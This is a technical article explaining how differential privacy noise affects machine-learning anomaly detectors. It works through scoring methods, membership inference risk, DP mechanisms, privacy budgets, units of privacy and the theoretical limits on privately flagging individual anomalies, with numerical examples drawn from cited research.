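# Differential privacy in machine-learning anomaly detectors: what the noise costs in detection and how to manage it

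## Anomaly detectors and the differential privacy guarantee

Anomaly detection finds records that differ markedly from most others in a collection. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, and hospitals use it to find abnormal heartbeats. People usually can't describe the anomalies in advance, so a program learns the pattern of ordinary records and flags records that don't fit it well. The ordinary records are usually about people, and a detector built from them can reveal facts about those people to anyone who can query it.

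Differential privacy (DP), which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, is a mathematical limit on this kind of leak. A computation satisfies DP if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of every output only slightly. Any useful computation that meets this condition must include random noise. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives the US standards agency NIST's official advice on judging other people's claims of DP.

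### How detectors score a record

Nearly every detector gives each record an anomaly score and raises an alert when the score passes a chosen threshold. Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy*, distinguish between detecting outliers, which are odd records in the detector's own training data, and detecting novelties, which are odd records that arrive later. The difference matters greatly for privacy because only the person behind an outlier contributed data to the detector.

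An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the record x and its reconstruction x̂. Because the middle layer cannot hold everything, the network learns mainly what most records share, and it reconstructs unusual records poorly. The builder typically sets the threshold from the training errors, for instance at their 99th percentile.

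Computer logs and other streams of events call for a sequence model. DeepLog, which Du and colleagues treat as the state of the art for logs, uses the last several events to assign a probability to each possible next event. It flags an event that is not among the few most likely. A natural anomaly score is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the event that occurred. The score is 0.7 for an event assigned a probability of 50% and 6.9 for one assigned 0.1%.

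Other detectors need no trained network and score a record by its surroundings. Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019), in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, define a (β, r)-anomaly as a record with at most β records, itself included, within distance r of it. The local outlier factor instead compares the density of records around a point with the density around its k nearest neighbours, so it can catch a payment that is unremarkable across the whole bank but odd for its own part of the data. Ezzeddine, Saad and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy for Anomaly Detection*, use it alongside the isolation forest, which cuts the data at random values of random features and counts the cuts needed to isolate a record. Anomalies take fewer cuts to isolate, so a low count is suspicious. Ezzeddine and colleagues also treat low values of the local outlier factor as anomalous,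 whereas in the original definition high values mark anomalies, so it is worth checking whether high or low scores mark anomalies before setting a threshold.

If past cases are labeled, the builder can train an ordinary classifier. For example, a bank with 300 confirmed frauds among a million payments can train a model to output the probability of fraud and use that as the score. Such a model detects frauds that resemble the 300 well but new kinds poorly. Builders often give the rare class extra weight in training so that the model learns to detect it, but then each of those 300 records strongly influences the result.

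### What a detector gives away

A model that performs well on an unusual record was probably trained on it. The model can learn to handle a common record from thousands of similar ones, but it can learn an unusual record only from that record itself. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) summarises a large literature finding that models memorise and leak some of their training samples, and that the leaked samples are often outliers.

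The standard test for such leaks is membership inference, an attempt to tell whether a given record was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to detect how a target model's predictions differ between its training inputs and other inputs. The attack needed only the target's outputs, and it worked on models trained by Google's and Amazon's commercial services, including one trained on hospital discharge data.

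An anomaly detector's score is especially useful to an attacker because it measures how familiar a record is. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, training four neural networks on each of five public collections of heartbeat recordings (electrocardiograms, or ECGs). Their weakest attacker saw one number per ten-second window, which for the autoencoders was the reconstruction error, and averaged it over each person's 50 best-rebuilt windows. With the cut-off set to wrongly flag about 1% of non-participants, the attack identified 67% of the participants in the test on BUTQDB, a small collection from wearable monitors. The same attack on the same type of autoencoder identified none on SHAREE, a much larger collection from people with high blood pressure.

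The 67% figure is weakened by two problems. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the non-participants came from other collections, so the attacker may partly have recognised a clinic's equipment rather than a person. A small cohort also leaves few people to test on, so any rate is coarse. It still seems right that a detector reveals more about each person when it has learned from fewer people.

A second leak involves no memorising. Under a neighbour rule, a record's label depends on other records, which Asif and colleagues regard as the main obstacle for any private method. Suppose β = 3 and an attacker who knows of three records in a neighbourhood asks for the label of one of them to find out whether Bob's record is there too. An anomalous label means Bob's record is absent, since it would have been the fourth, and a normal label means it is present.

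### Counting hits and false alarms

Noise that protects Bob will also move some scores across the threshold. A few standard quantities measure the damage to detection. Suppose a bank runs a detector on 10,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 120 | 9,780 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of records that are truly anomalous, is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Precision, the share of alerts raised by real anomalies, is 80 of 200, or 40%. Recall, the share of real anomalies that raise an alert, is 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate, the share of ordinary records that raise an alert, is 120 of 9,900, or about 1.2%.

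All of these except the base rate depend on the threshold. If the bank raises it until only 50 payments trigger an alert, 45 of them frauds, precision rises to 90%, recall drops to 45%, and the false-positive rate falls to 0.05%. To compare detectors without choosing one threshold, researchers plot curves across all thresholds. The AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly picked anomaly scores higher than a randomly picked ordinary record, so random guessing gives 0.5. The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, for which random guessing gives roughly the base rate, 0.01 for this bank. Du and colleagues prefer the AUPRC for rare anomalies because the AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when the base rate is low.

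### The guarantee

The formal definition concerns a randomised computation M, which in this setting might be a query, a training run or a whole detector. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The bound holds in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped. Neighbouring datasets differ in one record, which can be defined in two ways. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024), a textbook chapter, uses add/remove neighbours, where one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Under the exchange definition, both datasets have the same size and one record takes a different value. The choice affects how much noise is needed. In a table of counts by age group, removing a person changes one cell by 1, but exchanging a person can lower one cell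 and raise another, which doubles the total change that the noise has to cover. A stated ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition applies.

When δ = 0, ε limits how confident an attacker can become that a particular payment is in the data. An attacker who starts at even odds can reach odds of at most e^ε to 1 after seeing the output. That is a confidence of 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1. For ε = 10 the limit is above 99.99%, so the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing, although a real attack may fall far short of that limit.

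δ is a small allowance for exceeding the bound, and it needs to be much smaller than one over the number of records. A program that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise stays silent, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With 10,000 records and δ = 1/10,000 it would expose one person on average.

By design, DP limits only the effects of including a person's own record in the data. In the textbook chapter's example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premium of a smoker who took part. DP does not prevent this harm, because the finding would have been the same without that smoker. Likewise, a private fraud detector can learn that payments from a certain shop are usually fraudulent and then flag an honest customer of that shop.

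### Two kinds of noise

How much noise a computation needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one record can change the result:

Δf = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖ over all neighbouring D and D′.

A count has sensitivity 1. The average age of 10,000 people, with ages between 0 and 100, has sensitivity 100/10,000 = 0.01. The sum of a bank's payments has no finite sensitivity because a payment can be arbitrarily large, so the bank has to cap each payment first. A cap of £1,000 gives a sensitivity of 1,000 and alters only the extreme payments. DP-SGD, the usual way of training a neural network under DP, caps each record's influence on the model for the same reason.

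The Laplace mechanism publishes f(D) + Z, where Z comes from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric bell with a sharp peak and the density (1/2b)·e^(−|z|/b). Its scale is

b = Δf / ε.

This suffices because it limits how much more likely any output r is under D than under D′. The ratio of the two densities is e^((|f(D′)−r| − |f(D)−r|)/b). The difference in the exponent is at most the distance between f(D) and f(D′), which is at most Δf, so the ratio is at most e^(Δf/b) = e^ε. The average size of the error is b, and the chance of an error larger than t·b is e^(−t), so 95% of errors are within 3b.

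The Gaussian mechanism draws Z from a normal distribution and needs δ > 0. Its classical formula for the standard deviation is

σ = Δ₂f · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, for ε below 1,

where Δ₂f is the sensitivity as a straight-line distance, while the Laplace mechanism adds up the changes in all coordinates. At δ = 10⁻⁵ the formula gives σ = 4.84·Δ₂f/ε. For one count that is a bad bargain, since Laplace noise has a standard deviation of only 1.41/ε. With 100 counts, each of which the same record may shift by 1, the Laplace sensitivity is 100 and the straight-line sensitivity only 10, so the standard deviations become 141/ε for Laplace and 48/ε for Gaussian noise. Neural networks have thousands or millions of coordinates, which is why their private training uses Gaussian noise.

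The restriction to ε below 1 is easy to overlook. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, proved that the formula cannot hold for arbitrarily large ε, and derived the exact condition that σ must meet:

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

with Φ the cumulative normal distribution and Δ short for Δ₂f. Put ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵ into the classical formula and it returns σ = 0.48Δ. The exact condition shows that this much noise really gives a δ of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, more than double what the formula promised. At small ε the classical formula errs the other way and adds more noise than necessary. In the experiments of Balle and Wang, exact calibration removed at least a third of the noise variance, so there is little reason to use the old formula in a new detector.

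### Spending the guarantee

Most detectors publish more than one output. By the composition rule, if one output satisfies DP with ε₁ and another from the same data satisfies it with ε₂, the pair satisfies it with ε₁ + ε₂, because the two probability ratios multiply. The δs add up as well. The total ε and δ that a data owner allows for all releases from a dataset is its privacy budget. For many small releases, a sharper rule gives a lower total ε but adds an extra δ′ to the total δ. Under this rule, k releases at ε each have a total of √(2k ln(1/δ′))·ε + kε(e^ε − 1). One hundred releases at ε = 0.1 total 10 under plain addition and about 5.9 under the sharper rule with δ′ = 10⁻⁵. The εs don't add up for counts over separate records. If each login falls in exactly one hour, publishing all 24 hourly counts at ε = 0.1 still gives a total ε of only 0.1 for each login.

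Group privacy is the corresponding rule for several records. If M protects one record at ε, it protects any m records together at mε, and a nonzero δ grows to m·e^((m−1)ε)·δ. A fraud ring behind 20 payments, in data with ε = 0.1 per payment, has a joint guarantee of only ε = 2. This helps detection, since a large coordinated attack can show through noise that would hide any one of its payments. But it also weakens privacy for a heart patient with 200 ten-second windows in the training data. At ε = 0.1 per window, the patient as a whole has ε = 20, which is practically no protection.

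Under the last rule, post-processing, no later step can weaken the guarantee of a private output unless that step uses the raw data again. Rounding a noisy count therefore uses no privacy budget, and neither does replacing a negative count with zero or scoring new payments with a privately trained model. Some steps in building a detector do use the raw data again. Setting a threshold at the 99th percentile of the training errors is one, so it needs a share of the budget. Listing the outliers in the training set is another, and the guarantee from private training does not cover that list.

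### Forty failed logins

Suppose a company counts the failed logins on its network each night and wants to publish the number under DP. Last night there were 40. The sensitivity is 1, so the Laplace noise has a scale of 1/ε. The company sounds an alarm when the published number exceeds 25.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise scale b | 1 | 10 |
| Average size of the error | 1 | 10 |
| Range that holds 95% of published values | 37 to 43 | 10 to 70 |
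| Chance that the alarm stays silent | below 1 in a million | 11% |

At ε = 1 the noise makes no practical difference. At ε = 0.1 the alarm misses one such night in nine, and it also goes off on one in nine quiet nights with 10 failed logins. The size of the noise doesn't depend on the size of the count. On a network with 4,000 failed logins a night, an error of 10 is 0.25% of the count, and nobody would notice it even at ε = 0.1.

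The noise matters more when the count is small. If the company looks for logins from a country where it has no staff, and the true count is either 0 or 1, the natural rule is to sound the alarm when the noisy count is above 0.5. That rule gives the wrong answer 30% of the time at ε = 1 and 48% of the time at ε = 0.1, which is close to chance. DP is designed to hide whether any one record is present, and this alarm depends on detecting one record. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (Okada, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2015) calls outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks" for this reason. The outsourcing scheme in *DPOAD* (2022) handles the conflict by giving anomalous records less privacy than normal ones.

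The conflict is less severe when a detector only has to learn what ordinary records look like, since thousands of people share that pattern and no one person affects it much. Du and colleagues argue that noise in training can even help, because a model that cannot fit the few odd records in its training data will give them higher anomaly scores.

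## Deciding whose records to protect and where to add the noise

How much a given ε reduces detection depends heavily on choices made before training. The builder has to decide what will leave the organisation, who will see it and whose records the guarantee covers. These decisions limit where the noise can be added.

### What to release, and to whom

Suppose a bank builds a fraud detector from its customers' payments. If only its own fraud team sees the alerts, and the team can already look up any payment, adding noise to the alerts protects nobody. The risk starts when the bank sells the model, installs it on shop terminals, gives researchers a dataset, or otherwise releases information to people who can't look up the payments.

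*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making artificial records that resemble real ones, explains how such releases differ. A dataset made under DP is the safest to share because, by post-processing, any model trained on it is also private. It is also the hardest to make useful, because nobody knows in advance how people will use it. A model trained under DP only has to remain useful for one task, and it can make any number of predictions. The bank could also withhold an ordinary model and add noise to each prediction. This may take much less noise, but it protects only the predictions, and each one uses some of the privacy budget.

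A detector on a shop terminal has to be private from training onwards, because a thief can copy it and examine its parameters. If the detector runs on the bank's own server and returns only "approve" or "decline", the bank could instead add noise to its predictions.

None of this protects the stored payment records. NIST (2023) warns in draft guidelines that a breach of the raw data nullifies any DP guarantee for that dataset. A bank that fears theft needs strict access controls, or noise added to the data before they reach the bank.

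### One payment, one customer or one bank

DP hides whether any one record is in the data, and the builder decides what counts as a record. That definition is called the unit of privacy, and a value of ε means little without it. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) lists choosing the unit among the first steps of any deployment and argues that designers need much more detailed guidance on how to do so.

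Suppose the bank wants to publish how many payments a fixed rule flagged last week, with ε = 1. The true number is 400, and no customer made more than 50 payments.

| | Unit: one payment | Unit: one customer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1 | 50 |
| Average size of the error | 1 | 50 |
| Range that holds 95% of published values | 397 to 403 | 250 to 550 |

If the bank adds only enough noise for ε = 1 per payment, a customer with 50 payments has a guarantee of ε = 50, which is practically no protection. To give that customer ε = 1, the bank has to use ε = 0.02 per payment.

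The bank could count at most five payments per customer, which cuts the average error to 5. But a cap removes data from the most active accounts, and the bank is trying to catch thieves who empty an account in 50 quick payments. Counting customers instead of payments is often better. The number of customers with at least one flagged payment has a sensitivity of 1. So does a table that groups customers by how many flagged payments they have, because each customer is in only one group.

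*Detecting Anomalous LAN Activities under Differential Privacy* (Rattanavipanon, Ponnoprat and colleagues, 2022) applies this trick to computer networks. The researchers wanted to send 30 weekly traffic summaries from each of three university networks to an outside anomaly detector. The data recorded which devices had asked for the addresses of which others, something malware often does as it spreads. Removing one such link lowers the network's link count by 1, so protecting links takes little noise. Removing a device can lower the count by as much as the number of devices, which was 206 on the largest network. To protect devices, the researchers therefore published how many devices had contacted one, two, or at least three others.

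With links protected, the detector raised almost the same alarms on the noisy totals as on the real ones, even at low ε. With devices protected, it needed an ε of about 5, 6 and 12 on the three networks to recover roughly 75% of the alarms. These figures measure agreement with the detector's own alarms on data without noise, and nobody checked whether those alarms were real attacks. The device guarantee also looks weaker than stated. Rattanavipanon and colleagues assume that removing a device changes only one group count by 1. But if the requests that other devices sent to it disappear too, those devices lose a contact and may move to another group.

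How often totals are released matters as well as the unit of protection. When Rattanavipanon and colleagues published one network's totals daily instead of weekly, at ε = 4 and with only links protected, the share of alarms recovered fell from 100% to about 60% because the privacy budget was split across many more releases.

In model training, a per-record guarantee can be far weaker for a person with several records. For a typical DP-SGD run with ε = 2.85 per record, Kato, Xiong and colleagues (2023) calculated in *ULDP-FL* that the bound on ε rises to 2,100 for someone with 32 records and 11,400 for someone with 64. The conversion is loose, so the real leak may be far smaller. But even multiplying 2.85 by 32 gives 91, before allowing for the growth in δ.

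Their remedy is to limit each customer's total influence directly. In their main example, several credit card companies train one model together, and the same customer may hold cards with more than one of them. Each company clips the customer's contribution, using weights that keep the total across all companies within one bound, however many payments the customer made. This works only if the companies have already matched their customers' identities, which is itself a sensitive step.

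A whole bank can also be the unit of protection, if the banks want to hide their own data from each other. Suppose 20 banks publish their average fraud rate, with each bank's rate capped at 1%. One bank can change the average by up to 0.05 percentage points, so at ε = 1 the average error is 0.05 points, half of a true rate of 0.1%. The noise depends on the number of banks, so having millions of customers doesn't reduce it. For fine-tuning large language models, *How to DP-fy Your Data* puts the minimum at tens of thousands of units, which is easy to reach with customers but very hard with hospitals or businesses.

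Even a customer-level guarantee depends on imperfect identifiers. If each account has ε = 1, someone with two accounts has ε = 2. A payment between two customers also belongs to both, so hiding only the payer leaves the payee's side in the data. For a detector trained on people's records, the person is still the sensible default unit to protect, and the single record is a reasonable substitute only where most people contribute one. The builder can also promise both, such as ε = 0.5 for each payment and ε = 5 for each customer. *Hybrid-PDP* (2026) proposes a way to enforce record-level and user-level guarantees together.

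### The training record and the scored record

DP training protects the payments that a detector was trained on, and scoring new payments does not weaken that protection, however many are scored. The new payments themselves get no protection. If a shop sees that a payment scored 9.4 when most score below 1, it learns that this customer did something unusual, however small the training ε was.

People have long known about this gap. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) observed that memorisation is a worry during training but not during use, when a system may not need to keep its inputs. Someone whose card payment is checked for fraud also benefits immediately, while the benefit to someone who contributes training data is less clear. But a model's outputs can still reveal its inputs, and *Inference Privacy* (2024) cites studies in which attackers reconstructed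 them.

Ordinary DP is poorly suited to protecting the record being scored, because it would require any two payments to have similar chances of raising an alert. At ε = 1, a fraud could be at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to raise one as a legitimate payment, so a detector that caught 80% of frauds would also flag at least 29% of legitimate payments. *Inference Privacy* proposes a weaker guarantee. It adds noise to the input or the output so that an observer can't tell the record apart from others within a chosen distance of it. A £40 payment could then be indistinguishable from a £45 one, but a £40,000 payment would still stand out.

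Records that the detector scores can also become training data later. If the bank retrains every month on the past year's payments, a payment scored in January will be in the training data of twelve later models. At ε = 1 per model, the payment's total ε is 12 under plain addition. In a sequence model, the score of one event also depends on the events just before it, so anyone who sees the score may learn something about those events too.

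### Where the noise can go

*DP-UTIL* (2021) compares five places to add noise in machine learning: the input data, the objective that training minimises, the gradients, the finished model's parameters and the predictions. Adding noise to the objective or the finished parameters usually requires a simple model, because the builder has to prove how much one record can change the result. Anomaly detectors need a slightly different list of places, since many work from counts or distances and the data are often spread over many holders.

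| Where the noise goes | Who sees the real records | How the error changes with more data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw features | Only the holder of each record | In an average over n records, it falls as 1/√n |
| Each holder's report | Only the holder | In an average over n holders, it falls as 1/√n |
| Gradients | Whoever trains the model | In the average gradient of a batch of B records, it falls as 1/B |
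| Detector statistics | Whoever computes them | In a share or an average, it falls as 1/n |
| Published counts and scores | Whoever runs the detector | In a share, it falls as 1/n; in one record's score, it need not fall at all |

The first two rows are cases of local differential privacy, in which each holder adds noise before sending anything. In the later rows, a trusted party adds noise once, to a total. Error shrinks more slowly in the first two rows because every record carries its own noise.

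### Raw features

Adding noise to the data themselves makes everything computed from them private, including the detector, its threshold and its scores, but it takes a lot of noise. If a payment has 10 features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, swapping one payment for another can change all 10 by 1. Laplace noise at ε = 1 then needs a scale of 10 on every feature, which gives a standard deviation of 14. Averaging a feature over a million payments reduces the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.014, but the noise in a single payment is so large that it hides whether the payment is anomalous.

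A detector trained on such records learns that ordinary payments are spread over a region dozens of units wide. A real fraud differs from the typical payment by at most 1 on each feature, so it lies near the middle of that region and looks normal. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, says that adding noise to inputs is uncommon in machine learning because the noise may be too strong for learning to be possible.

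### Each holder's report

The holders can send much less than their full records. Suppose a million devices each run their own detector and know whether they are behaving anomalously. Each one has to send a single yes or no to a collector whom nobody trusts. The classic method is randomised response. Each device sends its true flag with probability

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite flag otherwise. The ratio p/(1 − p) is exactly e^ε, so the report satisfies local DP. *Learning Unknown Interdependencies for Decentralized Root Cause Analysis in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the same randomisation to yes-or-no anomaly flags.

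At ε = 1, each device reports its true status with probability p = 0.73. With a base rate of 0.1%, 1,000 of the million devices are anomalous, and about 731 of them report an anomaly. About 268,700 of the 999,000 ordinary devices also report one. Precision is therefore 731 out of roughly 269,400, or 0.27%, which is about one real anomaly per 370 alerts.

No cleverer report would do better. Local DP limits how much more likely any report is from an anomalous device than from an ordinary one, and Bayes' rule turns this into a ceiling:

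precision / (1 − precision) ≤ e^ε · base rate / (1 − base rate).

Randomised response reaches the ceiling exactly. At a base rate of 0.1%, ε must be at least 6.9 for half the alerts to be real, and at that ε each device gives the wrong answer in only one of every thousand reports.

The collector can still estimate how many devices are anomalous, because it knows how often devices lie. If Y of the n devices report an anomaly, an unbiased estimate of the true number is

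(Y − n(1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

With 269,403 reports, this gives (269,403 − 268,941) / 0.462 ≈ 1,000. The false flags fall on random devices, so most of their variation cancels in the sum. At ε = 1 the estimate's standard deviation is 0.96·√n, while the true number grows in proportion to n. A trusted collector who counted the real flags and added Laplace noise once would have a standard deviation of 1.4 for any number of devices.

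| Devices | Truly anomalous | Error with randomised response | Error with a trusted collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 96 | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 960 | 1.4 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 9,600 | 1.4 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a million devices give a poor estimate, and a hundred million give one accurate to about 10%. The method works much better for common events. If 20% of a million devices had some property, the estimate would be off by about 0.5%. The method can also detect a sudden change. If a worm raised the anomalous share of a million devices from 0.1% to 1%, the estimate would jump from around 1,000 to around 10,000, about nine standard deviations.

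Detecting a change in a population is therefore a good use of local noise. *Locally Private Parametric Methods for Change-Point Detection* (2026) gives the example of a city health office that monitors hospital admissions for outbreaks. The office needs to know whether the pattern of admissions has changed, but not which patients changed it.

Local noise also reduces accuracy less when each holder has many records and wants to hide individual ones. *Exploring the Integration of Differential Privacy in Cybersecurity Analytics* (Sedraoui, Benmachiche and colleagues, 2026) describes software agents that add noise to aggregates on each device before sending them to a company's central security system. If 1,000 offices each report a nightly count of failed logins at ε = 1 per login, each office's count is off by about 1, and the company's total by about 45. The central system doesn't have to be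 trusted with the exact counts, but the software in each office does. Secure aggregation can lower the error in the total further because each office then adds only a small share of the noise.

### Gradients and detector statistics

DP-SGD caps each record's gradient and adds noise to the sum over a batch, so whoever trains the model has to be trusted with the data. The cap is a weakness for anomaly detection because rare records tend to have the largest gradients, which it reduces most.

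Simpler detectors keep a few statistics, and noise can go straight into them. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy*, do this for streams such as the traffic of many household devices, some of which a botnet may take over at the same moment. For each stream they keep a CUSUM statistic, a running total of the evidence that the data now come from the changed distribution and not the old one:

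W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ln(f₁(x_t)/f₀(x_t))).

Here f₀ and f₁ are the probabilities of the observation x_t before and after the change. The method adds the statistics of all the streams together, adds Laplace noise to the sum, and raises an alarm when the noisy sum is large enough. One observation can move the sum by at most the range of the logarithm. If that range is infinite, the method truncates the logarithm, as the bank did with large payments. At the same rate of false alarms, the noise lengthens the delay before an alarm. The signal grows with the number of affected streams, but the noise needed to protect one observation stays the same.

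### A nearest-neighbour detector with noisy counts

Nearest-neighbour detectors are harder to make private because they normally keep every training record and measure distances to it. Rauch, Olatunji and Khosla (2021), in *Achieving differential privacy for k-nearest neighbors based outlier detection by data partitioning*, replaced the records with counts. They took reference data containing only ordinary records, scaled each feature to lie between 0 and 1, and divided its range into b equal intervals, which gives a grid of b^d cells for d features. They then counted the records in each cell and added Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each count once.

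To score a new record, the program starts at the record's own cell and works outwards, adding up noisy counts until the total reaches k. The anomaly score is the distance to the centre of the last cell. It is low in a crowded region, where the total reaches k right away, and higher in an empty one, where the program has to search further. A second version instead adds up the distances to all the records counted. The program adds noise to each cell's count only once, so it can score any number of new records without further privacy loss for the reference data.

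Rauch and colleagues tested it on five public datasets, four of them medical, and averaged the results over ten runs with different noise. The private detector came close to the ordinary one at ε = 0.15 on a lymph scan dataset with three features, and at ε = 0.3 on a diabetes dataset with eight. On breast cancer data with 30 features, its AUROC approached the ordinary detector's only at ε = 5. Coarse grids without noise often matched the exact method and occasionally beat it, perhaps because rounding removes irrelevant detail. On census income data, the private version matched the ordinary ones only because none of the detectors worked.

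The number of cells explains most of this pattern. The lymph data had 113 reference records. Two intervals per feature give 8 cells with about 14 records each, and at ε = 0.15 the average error is about 7 records per cell. The breast cancer data had 285 reference records, but two intervals on each of its 30 features make over a billion cells. Nearly all of them are empty, and the noise gives them false counts. More reference data would quickly improve results on the lymph data, because the counts grow while the noise stays the same, but it would barely help on the breast cancer data.

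The results probably look somewhat better than they should. Rauch and colleagues scaled the features with the exact maximum and mean of the reference data, which leaks a little about the most extreme record. They chose b for each dataset by the private detector's AUROC, apparently on the test sets, which were small (the lymph set had only six anomalies). They also used the exchange definition of neighbouring datasets but added only enough noise for the add/remove definition, so under their own definition the guarantee is 2ε.

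When scaling new data, their program moves any value outside the reference range to the edge of the grid. A payment 100 times larger than any before it then looks the same as one slightly above the old maximum, so a real system should flag out-of-range values separately.

### Published counts and scores

Adding noise only at the end is easy for counts, but a count of alerts has a sensitivity of 1 only if the rule that raises them is fixed. If the detector learned from the same payments without DP, removing one payment can also shift the model or its threshold and change hundreds of alerts. The count then needs far more noise, or the detector itself must be private.

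A bank can give noisy answers about new payments by splitting its dataset. It trains 100 ordinary detectors, each on a separate hundredth of its customers, and releases only a noisy count of how many would flag the payment. Each customer affects only one detector, and so at most one vote, however many payments that customer made. If 90 of the 100 detectors vote for an alert, noise at ε = 0.1 pushes the count below 50 less than 1% of the time. But every answer uses up some of the privacy budget, and each detector is trained on only a hundredth of the data, which may include very few examples of rare behaviour. For a system that scores thousands of payments a minute, training one private model is much more practical.

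Anomaly scores for the training records are the hardest to release, because each score can depend heavily on the record that differential privacy has to hide.

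## Asking whether one particular record is anomalous

A training record's score can reveal a lot about the record, so a cautious bank might release only a yes or a no. An outside auditor names a payment, and the bank's program returns yes if the payment is in the bank's data and is anomalous, and no otherwise. Asif and colleagues proved that DP makes even this answer unreliable and concluded that DP is "inherently incapable" of identifying anomalies accurately. The proof is correct, but the conclusion depends on how they phrased the question.

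### The limit

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record, and a yes-or-no question whose right answer is no for D and yes for D′. Let a be the chance that an ε-DP program wrongly says yes for D, and b the chance that it wrongly says no for D′. DP allows a yes to be at most e^ε times as likely for D′ as for D:

1 − b ≤ e^ε · a.

If a and b were both below 1/(1 + e^ε), the left side of the inequality would be above e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the right side below it, which is a contradiction. So the program errs on at least one of the two datasets with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε).

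| ε | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible error on the worse dataset | 0.475 | 0.269 | 0.047 | 0.007 |

At ε = 1, DP limits an attacker who starts at even odds to 73% confidence, and the auditor gets a wrong answer at least 27% of the time on one of the datasets. The two numbers add up to 100% because the attacker and the auditor are both trying to tell which of two nearly identical datasets the bank has.

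A program can do well on one dataset only by doing badly on the other. At ε = 1, if it wrongly returns yes for D 1% of the time, it can return yes for D′ at most 2.7% of the time, so it misses the anomaly at least 97% of the time. Allowing a small δ hardly helps, since it only lowers the minimum worst-case error rate from 1/(1 + e^ε) to (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε).

The limit weakens quickly as the datasets differ in more records. By group privacy, if D and D′ differ in m records, it becomes 1/(1 + e^(mε)). At ε = 0.1, that is 47.5% for one record and 0.7% for 50. The strength of the limit therefore depends on how many records would have to change before the right answer changed.

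### Why a lone anomaly is the worst case

Under the (β, r) rule, a record is anomalous if it is in the data and B, the number of records within distance r of it, is at most β. If the data contains c copies of an anomalous record, it stops being anomalous when all c are removed or when β + 1 − B records are added within distance r. The number of changes needed, d, is the smaller of c and β + 1 − B. For a normal record, d is B − β, the number of records within distance r that would have to be removed to make it anomalous.

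Asif and colleagues then build a program that computes the right answer and flips it with probability

e^(−ε(d−1)) / (1 + e^ε).

This satisfies ε-DP because adding or removing one record changes d by at most 1, and d is 1 on both sides wherever the right answer changes. They also prove that no other ε-DP program can match its accuracy on every dataset and exceed it on at least one.

Suppose β = 100 and ε = 0.1. A payment with 149 others nearby is normal and has d = 50, so the program is wrong only 0.4% of the time. An anomalous payment with no duplicates has d = 1, so the program is wrong 47.5% of the time, however empty its surroundings are. If there were ten identical payments far from everything else, the error rate would fall to 19%, but real anomalies rarely have duplicates. In the credit card data that Asif and colleagues tested, the private program did noticeably better than a coin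 toss only on the few anomalies that had duplicates.

The program does equally badly when the auditor describes a payment that isn't in the data, from a region with no payments at all. The right answer is no, but adding that one payment would change it to yes, so the program returns yes 52.5% of the time when the payment is there and 47.5% of the time when it isn't. In a crowded region it almost never returns yes. Its answers therefore reveal a good deal about whether the region is sparse but almost nothing about whether the record exists.

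### Asking about the region instead

The limit applies because an absent record counts as "not anomalous". Asif and colleagues considered dropping the requirement that the record be present, but kept it because otherwise an anomaly would look the same as a spot with no record. But an auditor who already holds the payment knows it exists and only needs to find out whether it is unusual.

Asif and colleagues do not work out what happens then, but it is easy to derive from their formulas. Let the question be whether at most β records lie within r of a given point. One record changes B by at most 1, so the number of changes needed is now

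d = β + 1 − B if the region is sparse, and d = B − β if it is not.

The same program with this d still satisfies ε-DP for everyone, including the anomalies. With β = 100 and ε = 0.1, a lone payment has d = 100, and the error falls from 47.5% to 0.002%. Publishing B with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε and comparing it with β + ½ is almost as accurate, and it also shows how sparse the region is.

This works only if β is large compared with 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, an error below 1% requires d ≥ 40, so a rule with β = 18 can't achieve that for any sparse region. A point whose neighbourhood is just below the threshold remains hard to classify, although a wrong answer there matters less.

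Rauch and colleagues built a practical detector from a grid of noisy counts, which is related to this method because the user supplies the record to be scored. Scoring new payments with a model trained under DP avoids the limit for the same reason.

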